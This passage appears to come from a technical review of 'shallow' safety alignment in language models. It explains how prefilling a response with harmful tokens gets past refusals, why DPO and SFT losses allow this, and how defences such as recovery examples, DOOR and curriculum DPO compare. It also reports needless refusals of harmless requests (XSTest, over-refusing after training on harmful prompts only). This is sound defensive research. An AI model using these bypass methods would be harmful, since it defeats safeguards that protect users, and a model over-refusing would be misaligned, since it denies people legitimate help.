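Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. Safety training usually only has to make a model start a refusal, because the base model can already continue one. When they made the base models begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. This leaves a model vulnerable when its response has already begun harmfully. Llama 2 7B Chat, which otherwise gave almost no harmful answers, gave one 42% of the time when its response began with five harmful tokens and 57% of the time when it began with 40.

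The model may still represent the text as harmful while it continues writing it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a linear classifier can detect harmfulness from a model's hidden states deep into a response, and more easily as the response gets longer. The signal is clear only at inserted tokens of the kind that mark the start of the assistant's turn, and is much weaker at the tokens the model has just written. This suggests that the model has information about the harm but doesn't use it to stop.

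### Why the loss permits a shallow solution

DPO's margin depends on the total log-probability of each response, so it doesn't matter which tokens account for a change. Suppose the reference model starts with a refusal 10% of the time and with a harmful answer 90% of the time. Training changes these figures to 99.9% and 0.1% and leaves all later token predictions unchanged. The log-ratio margin, before multiplication by beta, is then 9.1. At a beta of 0.5, the pair's gradient weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01, so training on it has nearly stopped. The model now almost always refuses, but if a response begins harmfully, the model continues it exactly as it would have before training.

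Beta affects how serious this is. At a beta of 0.1, the weight in the example is still 0.29, so later tokens continue to receive updates. DPO also lowers the probability of the later tokens in a harmful response, which SFT on refusals never does. But ordinary pairs contain no refusal that follows a bad opening, so the loss doesn't determine what the model should write after such an opening.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason, which applies to both SFT and DPO. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. This gradient is 0.9 for a token with a probability of 0.1, but only 0.01 for a token with a probability of 0.99. After the first few words of a refusal or a harmful answer, the rest becomes easier to predict, so the later tokens get smaller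 updates. Lyu and colleagues prove that if the base model gives each later token a probability above $1-\varepsilon$, the gradient of its predictions at those positions is at most proportional to $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ at the start of training.

The assumption is too strong for real text. When Lyu and colleagues measured two Llama models, the probability of later tokens rose to only around 0.5. That would halve the push on a token's logit rather than remove it, and the theorem's bound is too loose to be useful at that level. They present the measurements as support for a weaker version of the assumption.

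*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also argues that gradients concentrate on early tokens in SFT, RLHF and DPO, but attributes this to early tokens' influence on every later prediction. Qi and colleagues give a simpler explanation based on the training data. People writing SFT examples don't normally begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In RLHF, a policy that has learned to open with a refusal rarely samples a harmful opening, so the reward model rarely has a harmful continuation to penalize. Fresh samples, which help online training elsewhere, therefore don't fix this problem.

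### Examples that recover from a bad opening

The obvious remedy is to add training examples in which the model refuses after starting a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 harmful requests paired with refusals, and in half of them they placed up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. They mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other abilities. In tests that started the model's answer with harmful text, the rate of harmful answers fell from 42–57% to 3–5%. It also fell in two other kinds of attack, from 36.5% to 18.4% and from 54.9% to 11.3%. General quality fell slightly, with the win rate on the original AlpacaEval dropping from 51.8% to 49.5%.

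They also tried protecting the opening tokens during later fine-tuning, with a loss that penalizes drift from the chat model most heavily over the first five tokens. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, Llama gave harmful answers in 4.6% of cases with this loss and 88.9% with ordinary SFT. When the fine-tuning data were arithmetic problems, the loss lowered Llama's GSM8K accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4% but didn't lower Gemma's. This method protects the existing refusals without making them deeper. It works only if the person doing the fine-tuning uses it, so it is most useful to companies that sell fine-tuning as a service.

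Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, put recovery examples into a new loss, called DOOR. With $\hat r_\theta$ as DPO's implicit reward, the loss is

$$-\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, y_{l,<k}) \;-\; \frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

The first term of the DOOR loss is supervised training on a refusal $y_w$ that follows the opening tokens of a harmful response $y_l$. The second term lowers the probability of the harmful response. In DPO both updates shrink together, but in DOOR only the second shrinks, so training continues to reinforce the refusal after the harmful response has become unlikely.

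A variant, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for refusing, such as "cannot" after a harmful opening. It finds them by comparing a preference-trained model, such as one trained with DPO, with the reference model. This comparison is a practical use of DPO's token-level implicit reward.

The table gives results for Llama 3 8B, in percent. The first three columns show how often attacks succeeded. HellaSwag tests commonsense sentence completion, and XSTest measures refusals of requests that only look unsafe.

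| Training | Bad openings | Optimized prompts | Multi-turn | HellaSwag accuracy | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7 | 30.7 | 52.1 | 57.7 | 40.9 |
| SFT with recovery examples | 7.1 | 14.3 | 51.1 | 56.4 | 39.6 |
| DPO | 21.0 | 13.3 | 52.1 | 56.4 | 45.6 |
| DOOR | 5.5 | 9.3 | 48.9 | 56.5 | 40.7 |
| W-DOOR | 3.4 | 9.3 | 44.7 | 57.3 | 44.0 |

SFT with recovery examples already achieves most of DOOR's advantage over DPO on bad openings. The second term seems to help more against optimized prompts. No method helps much with attacks spread over several turns. DPO and W-DOOR also increased refusals on XSTest, by about five and three points, while DOOR left them unchanged. (The refusal rates are surprisingly high, even for the original model. XSTest also contains prompts that really are unsafe, and if the rates include those, many of the refusals were correct.)

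### Newer models and staged training

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) keeps the DPO loss but changes the order of the training data. The starting models were versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Yi 1.5 9B whose built-in safeguards other people had removed. A pair counts as easy if the model's answer to the prompt resembles the safe response more than the unsafe one. Training goes from easy pairs to hard ones in three stages, and the trained policy becomes the new reference model after each stage.

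The table gives the success rate of attacks that use bad openings, in percent, averaged over three training runs:

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Yi 1.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 88.8 | 82.0 |
| Standard DPO | 41.6 | 60.0 | 34.2 |
| Ordered pairs, fixed reference | 35.4 | 44.6 | 19.6 |
| Stages with new references, random order within each | 36.9 | 43.0 | 24.9 |
| Full method | 29.1 | 23.5 | 15.3 |

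On ordinary harmful prompts from other benchmarks, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 23.5% with standard DPO to 9.9%. Needless refusals on XSTest stayed at or near zero, and scores on two general benchmarks changed by at most about three points.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that their method makes safety training deeper. They measured how much training lowered the log-probability of each token in unsafe responses. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average reduction was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with their method, or 2.7 times as much. But the reduction over the whole response was also about three times as large as with standard DPO, so their method strengthened the effect throughout the response without increasing the later tokens' share of it.

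Updating the reference model also acts much like lowering beta. All the methods used a beta of 0.1, so standard DPO with a lower beta might achieve some of the gain. The order of the data helps too, as the row with ordered pairs and a fixed reference shows.

The reduction of 3.3 under standard DPO corresponds to a token becoming about 27 times less likely, so DPO affects tokens well beyond the opening. The models still failed a third or more of the tests with bad openings. This fits the idea that lowering the probability of harmful text isn't enough if the model has never learned to refuse at that point.

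Some of the weakness may come from the data. Before training, Kumar and colleagues had a judge model check two popular datasets. It rated 82.2% of the preferred responses in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe and 87.2% of the dispreferred responses in HH-RLHF as safe. The less harmful of two bad answers can still be the better one, so they go too far in describing PKU-SafeRLHF's labels as effectively inverted. But pairs of unsafe responses don't teach a model to refuse, and in earlier experiments on SafeRLHF, removing them made DPO considerably safer.

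*ShallowDefend* (2026) instead moves the safety decision by training a model to assess the request before replying. The trained model's divergence from the untrained model is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades during the reply. Changing the decision can still make the reply safer or less safe, although training also makes the reply itself somewhat more resistant.

### Is the weakness specific to DPO?

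Methods other than DPO also produce shallow safety training. Llama 2 Chat, one of the models in which Qi and colleagues first measured it, was trained with RLHF, and the theoretical explanations also apply to SFT.

DPO may still be more vulnerable than some alternatives. Zhao and colleagues found that DPO mainly changed the model's predictions for the first few tokens, while SFT with recovery examples spread its changes more evenly across later tokens. After a harmful opening, their DPO model was less likely than the original model to write the safe response, a form of likelihood displacement. But the SFT model had the advantage of training on recovery examples, and their main table doesn't show whether the DPO model did too. When they added such examples to DPO, it also became much more robust. They also trained for ten passes at ten times the learning rate of the original DPO experiments,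 and DPO lost more general ability than the SFT-based methods as training continued.

The earlier comparison of PPO and DPO on SafeRLHF found PPO's responses far safer, but it didn't test bad openings or measure changes by token. None of these studies trains SFT, DPO and PPO models from the same starting model on the same safety data and compares how deep the changes go.

In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct a light round of SFT on reasoning about harmful requests, then compared further training methods using the same prompts and similar amounts of computation. Online reinforcement learning with written-out reasoning gave the best balance between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests, ahead of reinforcement learning without reasoning and of both SFT and DPO with reasoning.

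That result can't be credited to the loss alone, because the online method also received scores for its own new responses. The prompts also mattered. When Kim and colleagues used only harmful prompts, the model's responses became very short and it began refusing harmless requests, so they added harmless and ambiguous prompts with a separate reward for helpfulness.
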